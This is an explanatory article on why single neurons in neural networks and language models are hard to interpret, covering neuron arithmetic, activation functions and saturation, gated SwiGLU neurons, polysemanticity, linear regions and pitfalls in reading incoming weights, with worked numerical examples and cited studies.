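# Why single neurons in neural networks are hard to interpret, and how researchers read them

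## What a neuron computes and what counts as interpreting it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. A neuron is a unit that performs one of these steps. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into numbers, pass the numbers through layers of neurons and other parts, and convert the result into a prediction of the next word. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what these networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Much of its early work on deep networks looked at neurons one at a time. If one neuron detected dogs and another detected wheels, a person could understand the network by listing what each neuron detected.

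*Decomposing language models into understandable components*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that each neuron performs simple arithmetic and that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly. But they do not know why all those operations together produce the behaviour they observe.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

A neuron takes a list of input numbers x, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, the bias b:

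z = w·x + b

Here w·x is shorthand for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on. The result z is the weighted sum, or pre-activation. The neuron then passes z through a fixed nonlinear function φ, and the output is its activation:

a = φ(z)

Take a neuron with three inputs, weights (2, 1.5, −1) and bias −1, and give it the input (1, 0, 0). Its weighted sum is 2×1 + 1.5×0 − 1×0 − 1 = 1. For φ, take the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The activation is then also 1. If every input is either off (0) or on (1), there are only eight possible cases:

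| Input | Weighted sum z | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The bias sets the threshold that the sum of the weighted inputs must exceed for the neuron's activation to rise above zero. With a bias of −1, the sum must be greater than 1.

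Even a neuron this small is hard to describe in words. Calling it a detector for the first input, which has the largest weight, is right in six of the eight cases but wrong for (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The rule "x₁ + x₂ is greater than x₃" gets all eight right, but it doesn't distinguish an activation of 0.5 from one of 2.5, and it is hardly a concept. Inputs in a real network can also take any value, not just 0 and 1. The inputs (0, 4/3, 0) and (1.5, 0, 1) both give a weighted sum of 1, as does (1, 0, 0), so the activation alone can't distinguish them. A neuron in a language model has thousands of inputs, so there are many more ways to reach the same sum.

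Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero, though *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, counts any positive activation as firing. That rule suits ReLU, whose output is never negative, but works less well for the gated neurons in many current models. Gated neurons multiply two weighted sums together and can produce large negative activations as well as large positive ones. Each sign, or pole, can have its own meaning.

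### Layers and training

A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs, each with its own weights and bias. The activations of one layer feed into later layers. Without the nonlinear function φ, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

Nobody picks the weights by hand. Developers start from random values and adjust them by gradient descent, a procedure that needs a single number to push down. That number is the loss, a measure of how far off the network's predictions are. For a language model the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that really came next. At each training step the procedure calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, ∂L/∂w. Each weight then takes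 a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose the example neuron outputs 1 for (1, 0, 0) but the right output is 3, and the loss is the squared error, (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient for the first weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight increases from 2 to 2.4, and by the same calculation the bias increases from −1 to −0.6. The other two weights don't change, because their inputs are zero, which makes their gradients zero. On the same input the neuron now outputs 1.8, and the loss falls to 1.44.

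A real training run does this to millions or billions of numbers at every step. The loss is the only criterion, and in ordinary training it contains no term that favours weights a person could name. Gradient descent will enlarge a second weight if that lowers the loss, even when the inputs it helps with are unrelated to the ones that shaped the first weight. Training may still produce neurons that line up with familiar concepts, but researchers have to examine trained networks to find out how often.

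### Where neurons sit in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer of the model takes its inputs from this list and adds its results back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one transformer layer as two additions:

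h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The letter h stands for the residual stream. Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from other positions in the text. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the layer that contains the neurons. It processes each position separately, so any information a neuron uses about earlier words must have reached its position through attention. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Attention and the MLP only add to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have contributed. This lets researchers ask what a single component added.

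In its basic form the MLP layer computes

MLP(h) = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

This is the single-neuron formula applied to all the neurons at once. Each row of the matrix W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, and each column of W₂ holds one neuron's outgoing weights. An MLP layer usually has far more neurons than the stream has coordinates for them to take inputs from or add results to.

A neuron therefore adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If the example neuron's outgoing vector is (0.5, −2, 0), then on the input (1, 0, 0), where its activation is 1, it adds (0.5, −2, 0) to the stream. On (1, 1, 0), its activation is 2.5, so it adds (1.25, −5, 0), the same vector scaled by 2.5. It matters a good deal for interpretation that many different inputs can make a neuron fire, while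 what it adds can vary only in size and, if the neuron is gated, in sign.

### Features, directions and neurons with several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a passage is in French or that a bracket is still open. A single neuron might represent a feature, for example by firing only on French. If no neuron does this, a fixed weighted combination of activations might still track French very well, such as half of one neuron's activation plus a second neuron's minus a third neuron's. Researchers call such a combination a direction, because a layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the weights define an arrow in that space. These axes are the neuron basis. A single neuron corresponds to an arrow along one axis.

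A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the best-known case of polysemanticity, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers attribute such cases to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes them, using polysemanticity for something people observe in neurons, whatever its cause.

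The word "seemingly" matters in the definition because inputs that look unrelated may share a concept the observer lacks. A commenter on the same post imagines someone studying a unit whose activation rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. The observer concludes that the unit must be polysemantic, but it tracks entropy, a physical quantity that rises in both cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one takes to be a single concept. Barez and colleagues go further and allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but that have no natural description in human terms. They also set a stricter test for polysemanticity than most. A neuron must fire strongly on two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the model's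 behaviour with respect to both.

For years, most researchers believed that polysemanticity made most neurons in language models unreadable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still called splitting a network into its neurons the naive approach. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and work by Cammarata and others seriously disputed this belief with evidence from language models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then disputed some of their conclusions.

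### Three claims about a neuron

Barez and colleagues set two conditions for showing that a neuron stands for the concept "blue". Its activation must be large on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and when a researcher raises or lowers that activation, the model's output must shift towards or away from blue things. Each condition needs its own evidence.

An interpretation of a neuron can claim that certain inputs make it fire. A researcher can check this by running a lot of text through the model and recording the neuron's activations. An interpretation can also claim that the neuron's firing has certain effects downstream. Checking this means examining the neuron's outgoing vector or intervening, for example by setting the activation to zero and seeing what the model then gets wrong (an ablation). Sharkey and colleagues also treat the causes of a component's activation and its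 downstream effects as separate things to explain.

A further claim is that a short description predicts both the triggers and the effects when tested on text its writer has never seen. A log of every passage on which a neuron fired would be accurate about its triggers, but it would predict nothing about the next passage. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives an example of the kind of description researchers want. The language model GPT-4 wrote it for a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2: "this neuron activates for military related words". The description is short, and anyone can test it. It may be too broad, if the neuron fires only on military ranks. It also doesn't predict how the neuron affects GPT-2's output.

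A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another, for example when its effect is easy to describe but its triggers are not. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have no subject in common, and an automatically written description of the neuron's triggers doesn't mention the name they share. On both prompts, the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". It does so through negative activations, adding its outgoing vector with the sign reversed, so a researcher who collected only its highest positive activations would have missed this effect. Two prompts don't establish that the neuron adds "John" every time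 it fires.

A neuron might also fire on exactly one recognisable thing but have an outgoing vector so small, or so little used by later layers, that the model behaves the same without it. Tigges and colleagues found that they could remove most of the weaker activations in a model with a modest loss in performance, so an accurate description of a neuron's weak activations may describe something the model barely uses. However, ablation can miss a neuron's contribution, because removing the neuron changes little if others supply the same information.

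Someone may have a good sense of what a neuron responds to and what it adds, and still be unable to write a description that lets another person predict when it will fire. Tigges and colleagues test for this by giving another model only the description and having it predict the neuron's activations. They name three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be unreadable: they might rarely have an identifiable role in the computation, fire on inputs too varied for any short description, or be hard to describe precisely enough to predict when and how strongly they fire.

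Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on which claim a researcher tests. The "John" neuron is polysemantic if judged by the subjects of the texts that trigger it, but has one meaning if judged by what it added on those two prompts. Two people could therefore report opposite results about it without either having made a mistake.

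## Checking the nonlinearity: sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and gated units

A weighted sum of −5 gives an activation of almost exactly −1 in a tanh neuron, 0 in a ReLU neuron and 0.007 in a sigmoid neuron. Anyone interpreting a neuron's activations needs to know which nonlinear function φ it uses. They also need to know which part of φ the neuron's weighted sums usually fall on, because a change in the sum changes the activation more where φ is steep than where it is flat.

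### Five functions and their flat regions

The slope φ′(z) is how fast the activation changes with the weighted sum z. Where the slope is close to zero, the neuron is saturated, and z can change a lot with little effect on the activation. Older networks mostly used the sigmoid and tanh. ReLU became the usual choice in the early 2010s, and many language models now use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth functions similar to ReLU.

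| Name | Formula | Range | Slope | Flat region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, σ | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | 0 to 1 | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | both ends |
| tanh | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | −1 to 1 | 1 − tanh²(z) | both ends |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 upwards | 0 if z < 0, 1 if z > 0 | every negative z |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | about −0.17 upwards | Φ(z) + z p(z) | large negative z |
| SiLU, or Swish | zσ(z) | about −0.28 upwards | σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | large negative z |

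In the GELU row, Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and p(z) is the height of the curve at z.

The next table gives the activation at five weighted sums, with the slope in brackets:

| z | Sigmoid | tanh | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 (0.007) | −0.9999 (0.0002) | 0 (0) | −0.000001 (−0.000007) | −0.033 (−0.027) |
| −1 | 0.269 (0.197) | −0.762 (0.420) | 0 (0) | −0.159 (−0.083) | −0.269 (0.072) |
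| 0 | 0.5 (0.25) | 0 (1) | 0 (none) | 0 (0.5) | 0 (0.5) |
| 1 | 0.731 (0.197) | 0.762 (0.420) | 1 (1) | 0.841 (1.083) | 0.731 (0.928) |
| 5 | 0.993 (0.007) | 0.9999 (0.0002) | 5 (1) | 5.000 (1.000) | 4.967 (1.027) |

ReLU has a corner at zero and so no slope there. Software picks a value, usually 0.

The sigmoid and tanh are the same curve at different scales. Multiplying the top and bottom of σ(2z) by e^z gives

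σ(2z) = e^z / (e^z + e^(−z))

and doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2σ(2z) − 1 = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) = tanh(z)

A tanh neuron is a sigmoid neuron with its weights and bias doubled and its output stretched to run from −1 to 1. These changes make tanh steeper, with a slope of 1 at its centre. They also mean that a weighted sum of zero gives an activation of 0 rather than the sigmoid's 0.5, which turned out to matter a lot in training.

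The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. With s = σ(z), the slope is s(1 − s), which equals 0.25 − (s − 0.5)². A square can't be negative, so the slope is largest when s = 0.5, which happens at z = 0.

### Vanishing gradients

A weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. Along any one path through the network, each later layer multiplies the weight's gradient by the slope of its activation function times a weight. Ten sigmoid slopes multiply to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about 0.000001. Unless the weights along the path are large enough to compensate, the early weight hardly changes during training. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

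Hochreiter's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), analysed the problem in recurrent networks. These process a sequence one step at a time, feeding their own activations back in as inputs. An error travelling back through ten time steps is therefore multiplied by a slope and a weight at each step, just as it would be at each of ten layers. In Hochreiter's runs, sigmoid activations mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, where the slope averages 0.22, and the weights had an average size of 0.1 at the start of training. Along a single path, each step thus shrank the error to about 0.022 of its size, leaving roughly 3 parts in 10¹⁷ after ten steps. A network has many such paths, but their contributions differ in sign and partly cancel.

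The thesis concludes that this product shrinks or grows exponentially and is very hard to hold near 1. When it grew, training became unstable, and some weights became too large for the computer to store.

Large weights don't solve the problem for sigmoid neurons. Hochreiter points out in a later article, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, that slope times weight is always below 1 if the weight is smaller than 4. A larger weight usually also makes the weighted sum larger, which puts the neuron on a flat part of the curve. For a sigmoid neuron with no bias and one input of 0.9, slope times weight is 0.21 at a weight of 1, 0.24 at a weight of 2, and only 0.006 at a weight of 8.

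The article also reports experiments on this, using sequences whose last symbol repeats the first. With a gap of 4 steps, a standard gradient method learned the task in at most 78% of trials, depending on the learning rate. With a gap of 10, it never learned the task, even after five million training sequences.

An early neuron in such a network may therefore have weights close to its random starting values. It will still respond more to some inputs than to others, even though training didn't produce that pattern, and a determined observer could probably think of an explanation for it.

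### What happened to saturated layers

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, observed neurons saturating. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each to identify the shapes in small synthetic images, and recorded the activations on a fixed set of 300 test images throughout training.

In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, activations in the last hidden layer fell to nearly 0 early in training, while activations in the layers below averaged more than 0.5. The last layer stayed saturated until around epoch 100 (an epoch is one round of training) and then slowly recovered, but in a network with five hidden layers, the last layer never recovered.

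Glorot and Bengio offer a hypothesis about the cause. At the start of training, the lower layers transform the image more or less at random, so the last hidden layer holds little useful information. The quickest way to lower the loss is to adjust the output layer's biases and push the unhelpful activations towards 0. This does no harm in a tanh network, where the slope is greatest at 0, but a sigmoid is nearly flat when its activation is close to 0, so the gradients that would make the lower layers useful can't reach them.

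The tanh networks saturated too, but one layer at a time, starting with the first hidden layer and moving upwards. Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. By the end of training, most of the activations were close to −1, 0 or 1. Glorot and Bengio also tried the softsign function, z/(1 + |z|), which flattens out more slowly than tanh. Many of its activations ended up between 0.6 and 0.8 in absolute value, on the bend of the curve, where the neuron is nonlinear but gradients still get through.

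The usual random starting weights were part of the problem, because they cut the variance of the gradient to a third at every layer, even for neurons on the steepest part of tanh. Glorot and Bengio proposed starting weights with a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the sizes of the layers on either side, to keep the gradient roughly the same size across layers.

### Yes-or-no neurons and graded neurons

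Saturation also determines what kind of description can fit a neuron. Suppose the three-input neuron from before, with weights (2, 1.5, −1) and bias −1, has a sigmoid instead of a ReLU. The input (0, 0, 0) gives 0.27, (0, 1, 0) gives 0.62, (1, 0, 0) gives 0.73 and (1, 1, 0) gives 0.92. None of these values is close to 0 (off) or 1 (on). The output is a graded mixture of the inputs, so describing it well requires stating how much each input counts.

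If we multiply all the weights and the bias by ten, the four outputs become 0.00005, 0.993, 0.99995 and practically 1. The neuron is then saturated on seven of the eight possible inputs, and on those seven the rule "x₁ + x₂ is greater than x₃" predicts its output to within 0.01. On the eighth, (1, 0, 1), the weighted sum is exactly zero and the output is 0.5. The differences in strength that the rule missed in the ReLU version have almost disappeared from the output, so the rule doesn't have to account for them.

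A saturated neuron is therefore easier to describe in words, as long as it reaches both ends of its range. Early in training, the top-layer neurons in Glorot and Bengio's sigmoid networks were saturated at 0 for almost every image, so their outputs barely distinguished one image from another.

Saturation can also mislead researchers who estimate a neuron's contribution from gradients, because the gradient can be almost zero even when the network depends on the neuron's output. A tanh neuron's output ranges from −1 to 1 and can be as far from zero when negative as when positive, so a description of its positive activations covers at most half of what it does.

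### ReLU and neurons that never fire

ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive weighted sum, however large, so the slopes along a path of ten firing neurons multiply to 1. The weights can still make the gradient vanish or explode, but ReLU does not add to the problem.

*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al., 2011) reported that deep ReLU networks reached their best performance on large labelled datasets without unsupervised pre-training. Until then, deep networks had mostly depended on this preliminary round of training on unlabelled data. ReLU also takes little compute, and it outputs exact zeros, so only about half of the neurons in a freshly initialised network are active on a given input. AlexNet, the image model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used ReLU.

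ReLU's exact zeros help interpretation. When a neuron's activation is 0, the neuron adds nothing to the next layer on that input, and a researcher can ignore it. But ReLU turns every negative weighted sum into 0, whether it was −0.5 or −20, so the activation doesn't show whether the neuron was close to firing. Above the threshold, the activation doesn't saturate and is a graded mixture of the inputs. Because a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, a list of the inputs with the highest activations at least covers the right end of the range.

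The flat side also creates neurons that never fire. With ReLU, the same example neuron outputs 2.5 on the input (1, 1, 0). If the right output is 0 and the loss is squared error, the gradient is 2 × 2.5 = 5 for the first two weights and for the bias. A learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to (1.5, 1, −1) and the bias to −1.5, and the neuron now outputs 1 on this input, which is closer to 0. A learning rate of 0.6 instead changes the weights to (−1, −1.5, −1) and the bias to −4. The weighted sum is then −4 or lower on all eight inputs, so the slope is 0 on all of them. Every gradient for the neuron's own weights is therefore 0, and gradient descent can't change those weights to make it fire again.

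Practitioners call a ReLU neuron dead if it outputs zero for every input. In a deep network, changes in earlier layers may revive it by changing its inputs. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope (often 0.01) for negative sums, was one attempt to fix dead neurons. A dead neuron needs no interpretation, but a neuron that fires very rarely can look dead in a small sample of text.

GELU and SiLU curve smoothly near zero, where ReLU has a sharp corner. Both are close to ReLU when the weighted sum is far from zero, and interpretability researchers have often treated them as ReLU. The difference is visible for weighted sums between roughly −5 and 0. SiLU dips to about −0.28 at a weighted sum of −1.28 and rises towards zero on either side, so weighted sums of −1 and −1.6 both give an activation of −0.269. These small negative values are easy to overlook in a plain neuron, but a gated neuron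 multiplies them by another number, which can be large.

### Gated neurons

Model families such as PaLM, Llama and Qwen use a gated neuron called SwiGLU. Each neuron has two incoming weight vectors, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

Here g·x is the gate sum and u·x the up sum. These neurons often have no bias.

Both sums can be negative while the activation is positive. Take the input x = (1, 2), a gate vector g = (1, −1) and an up vector u = (0, −1). The gate sum is 1 − 2 = −1 and the up sum is 0 − 2 = −2. SiLU(−1) is −1 × 0.269 = −0.269, so the activation is −0.269 × −2 = 0.54. With ReLU as the gate function it would have been 0. A few more combinations show how the signs work:

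| Gate sum | Up sum | SiLU(gate sum) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.858 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.858 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.269 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.269 | 0.54 |
| −5 | −2 | −0.033 | 0.07 |

When the gate sum is positive, the gate is open and the activation has the same sign as the up sum. When the gate sum is slightly negative, the activation has the opposite sign and is usually small. Since SiLU never goes below −0.28, if both sums are negative, the up sum would have to be −20 or lower for the activation to match the 5.72 in the first row. When the gate sum is very negative, the neuron is saturated, meaning the gate is practically closed and changing the up sum has almost no effect.

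The small negative gate values seem to matter in at least one real model. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes neuron 9634 in layer 31 of the open model OLMo-7B, which generally counteracts whatever push towards or away from the word "again" is already present in the residual stream. But on some tokens where "again" is a plausible next word, such as "once", the gate sum is slightly negative and the up sum is positive, so the activation is negative and the neuron strengthens "again" instead. Someone who treated SiLU as ReLU would expect the neuron to do nothing there. Gerstner and Schütze believe they are the first to show that negative values of SiLU can play a crucial role. However, their evidence comes from the weights and activations of a single neuron, and they did not remove it to see whether the model's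 predictions changed.

The large negative activations are better established. Neuron 10972 in layer 30 of the same model fires negatively in contexts that lead up to an expression of time, which promotes the word "when". In contexts that neither lead up to an expression of time nor contain anything related to time, it fires positively and suppresses "when".

Training makes one pole of a gated neuron positive, but the choice is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both the up vector and the outgoing vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of an activation can therefore be interpreted only together with the outgoing vector. The gate and up sums also can't be recovered from the activation alone. For example, a gate sum of 3 with an up sum of 2 gives about the same activation as a gate sum of 6 with an up sum of 0.96.

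Gerstner and Schütze compared the gate and up vectors of neurons in 12 models and found that in most neurons the two are close to perpendicular, so a gated neuron is usually not just a plain one with an odd curve. The two vectors can still relate to the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1), where 1 would mean the same direction. A neuron that used them as gate and up vectors would fire strongly and positively only if both coordinates were positive, which is a stricter test for (1, 1) than either vector provides alone. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and saw it in several of the neurons they studied closely. Those neurons came from the last layers, and they had picked them for being easy to interpret.

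The shape of the gate function affects how a trained model uses its neurons, even when it makes little difference to the model's performance. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained small language models with SiLU replaced by a function that rises to a peak at a gate sum of 0.88 and then falls back to zero. The loss stayed within about 0.12% of that of ordinary SwiGLU models. But when they removed the region above 0.88 from already trained SwiGLU models, the loss rose by 0.40 in models with 9 million parameters and by 0.96 in models with 30 million. Capping the gate's output, which keeps the gate open but limits how far, raised the loss by only 0.03 and 0.12 respectively. This suggests that whether the gate was open mattered more in these models than exactly how far, though they are tiny by current standards.

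In the modified models a very large gate sum closes the gate, so a researcher who assumed that larger sums mean stronger firing would misread every neuron. Other researchers have changed the nonlinearity to make neurons easier to read, for example by using a function called SoLU.

### Linear regions and the polytope argument

A nonlinearity also limits what a researcher can say about a whole layer. On any given input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once the pattern of on and off is fixed, no nonlinearity remains, and the network is just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

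A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = A − 2B

It computes four different linear functions, depending on which neurons are on:

| A | B | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| off | on | −2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| on | on | −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 |

The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ divide the input plane into four regions, each with its own function. Each additional neuron adds another boundary. In deeper networks, the boundaries from later layers bend where they cross those from earlier layers, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

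Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture proposed these regions as the basic units for describing a network. They call the regions polytopes, the mathematical name for flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions, and label each one with a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. Neighbouring regions differ only in whether a single neuron is on, so the network usually treats them similarly.

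Their argument is aimed at the view that features are directions, where an activation vector's direction carries its meaning and its length measures how strongly the feature is present. On this view, making the vector longer shouldn't change what it means, but in a ReLU network it can. In the example, the input (0.6, 0.2) gives A = 0 and B = 0.4. Doubling the input to (1.2, 0.4) switches A on and gives A = 0.6 and B = 0.8, which changes the direction of the next layer's activations. A list of directions and their meanings would therefore also have to state the range of strengths over which each meaning holds.

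The example depends on A having a bias. ReLU(2z) equals 2 × ReLU(z), so in a network without biases, doubling the entire input never switches a neuron on or off. The argument still holds, because doubling one feature while the others stay the same can switch neurons on or off, with or without biases. This case is more relevant to language models, where many components add to the same residual stream.

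How much this matters in practice is less clear, and some of Black and colleagues' evidence favours directions. They grouped inputs to an image model and to the language model GPT-2 by their on/off patterns and found groups with a single recognisable meaning, as the polytope view predicts. But when they used a standard method to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2, these were also largely monosemantic, across many regions. And when they scaled up the image model's activations for a picture of a cougar, its answer changed to cheetah, which is wrong but still a big cat. Directions alone therefore describe a ReLU network incompletely, but they still seem useful. A complete description by regions would be too long for anyone to read, because there are exponentially many of them.

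The regions are also exact only for piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. GELU and SiLU make the boundaries gradual. With SwiGLU, the activation isn't linear even inside a region, because when the gate is open it is roughly (g·x)(u·x), the product of two sums. If the gate sum is 10 and the up sum is 1, the activation is about 10. Doubling the input doubles both sums and raises the activation to about 40.

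### Plotting the weighted sums

All of this leads to a check that takes little effort and should come before any attempt to name a neuron. Run a large and varied sample of text through the model, record the neuron's weighted sum at every token (both sums, for a gated neuron), and plot how the values are distributed. Averages are no substitute for the plot. A sigmoid neuron with an average activation of 0.5 may output 0.5 every time, or 0 half the time and 1 the other half. What to count depends on the nonlinearity:

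| Nonlinearity | What to count | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | sums beyond −4.6 and 4.6, where the slope is below 0.01 | many at both ends: a yes-or-no test; nearly all at one end: an almost constant output |
| tanh | sums beyond −3 and 3, where the slope is below 0.01 | as for the sigmoid, but each end is a pole and needs its own description |
| ReLU | sums above 0 | none: silent on this sample; nearly all: the neuron is acting as a plain weighted sum |
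| GELU, SiLU | sums between −5 and 0 | many: the neuron is not equivalent to a ReLU neuron |
| SwiGLU | each of the four sign combinations of gate and up sum | shows which poles occur, and whether negative gate sums produce any sizeable activations |

The cut-off of 0.01 is a matter of convenience, and a stricter or looser one would do as well.

A neuron with a count of zero is silent only on the sample tested, and may still fire on other text. If a neuron fires on one token in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 tokens will miss it about 82% of the time, and a sample of 300,000 will miss it about 5% of the time. The type of text also matters. For example, a neuron that responds only to Icelandic legal terms will look dead in a sample of English news.

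It also helps to add up the sizes of the activations, not just count them, because rare values can matter most. In the SwiGLU models that Ge and colleagues trained, gate sums above 0.88 made up only 3% to 5% of cases but accounted for 34% of the gate's total squared output in the smaller models and 51% in the larger ones. Tigges and colleagues similarly found that neurons in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had most of their influence on later layers when their activations were above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. A researcher choosing example texts for a gated neuron should take them from both ends of its activation range and keep the two sets separate.

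## Reading the incoming weights

A plot of weighted sums shows how often a neuron fires but not what makes it fire. To look for the cause, researchers can read the incoming weights, which are exact and require no sample of text. If the largest weight belonged to an input labelled "French", a researcher might guess that the neuron detected French. But most neurons in a language model have no labelled inputs, and even with labels, the guess can be wrong.

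### Many inputs, one sum

The example neuron has weights (2, 1.5, −1) and bias −1, so its weighted sum on the input (1, 0, 0) is 1. The input (0, 2, 1) has no nonzero coordinate in common with the first, but it gives the same sum, because 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 1.

To find every input with this sum, start from (1, 0, 0) and look for changes δ that leave the sum alone. Adding δ to the input adds w·δ to the sum, so the condition is w·δ = 0. The change (1, 0, 2) meets it, since 2 − 2 = 0, and so does (0, 2, 3), since 3 − 3 = 0. The inputs with a sum of 1 are therefore

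(1, 0, 0) + p(1, 0, 2) + q(0, 2, 3)

for any numbers p and q. Setting p = −1 and q = 1 gives (0, 2, 1). These inputs form a plane, a two-dimensional set in a three-dimensional space. With d inputs, the set has d − 1 dimensions. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so for any one weighted sum there are 4,095 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting it.

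A neuron can have a meaning even if many different inputs produce the same output. A perfect detector of French, for example, would give the same output for a million different French passages. Whether the neuron has a meaning depends on whether the inputs that share a sum also share something a person could name. We can't determine this from the weights, because they don't show which inputs actually occur. If each input to the example neuron is always 0 or 1, then (1, 0, 0) is the only combination with a sum of 1, and no other point on the plane ever occurs.

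The same gap affects a more hopeful way of reading weights, which treats them as a template. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron that fires more the better the input fits its pattern of weights. Among all inputs of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as the weights gives the largest weighted sum. For the example neuron, that input is a positive multiple of (2, 1.5, −1). Its third coordinate is negative, so the neuron never receives it if inputs can only be 0 or 1.

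### Large weights on irrelevant inputs

A weight can be large even if its input has nothing to do with what the neuron detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) made this point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers in that field often trained a classifier on many sensors at once and assumed that the sensors with large weights marked the brain regions involved.

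Their simplest example has two sensors. The first picks up the signal of interest s plus a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. With a signal of 1 or −1 and a disturbance of 3 or −3, the four possible cases are:

| Signal s | Disturbance d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
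|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The sensor x₂ has the same value whether the signal is 1 or −1. It has a large weight because it cancels the disturbance in x₁. Someone who saw only the weights would wrongly conclude that both sensors respond to the signal equally strongly, in opposite directions.

An irrelevant input can even have the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the two classes differ in x₁ but not in x₂, and the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone. The best linear classifier gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 2, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

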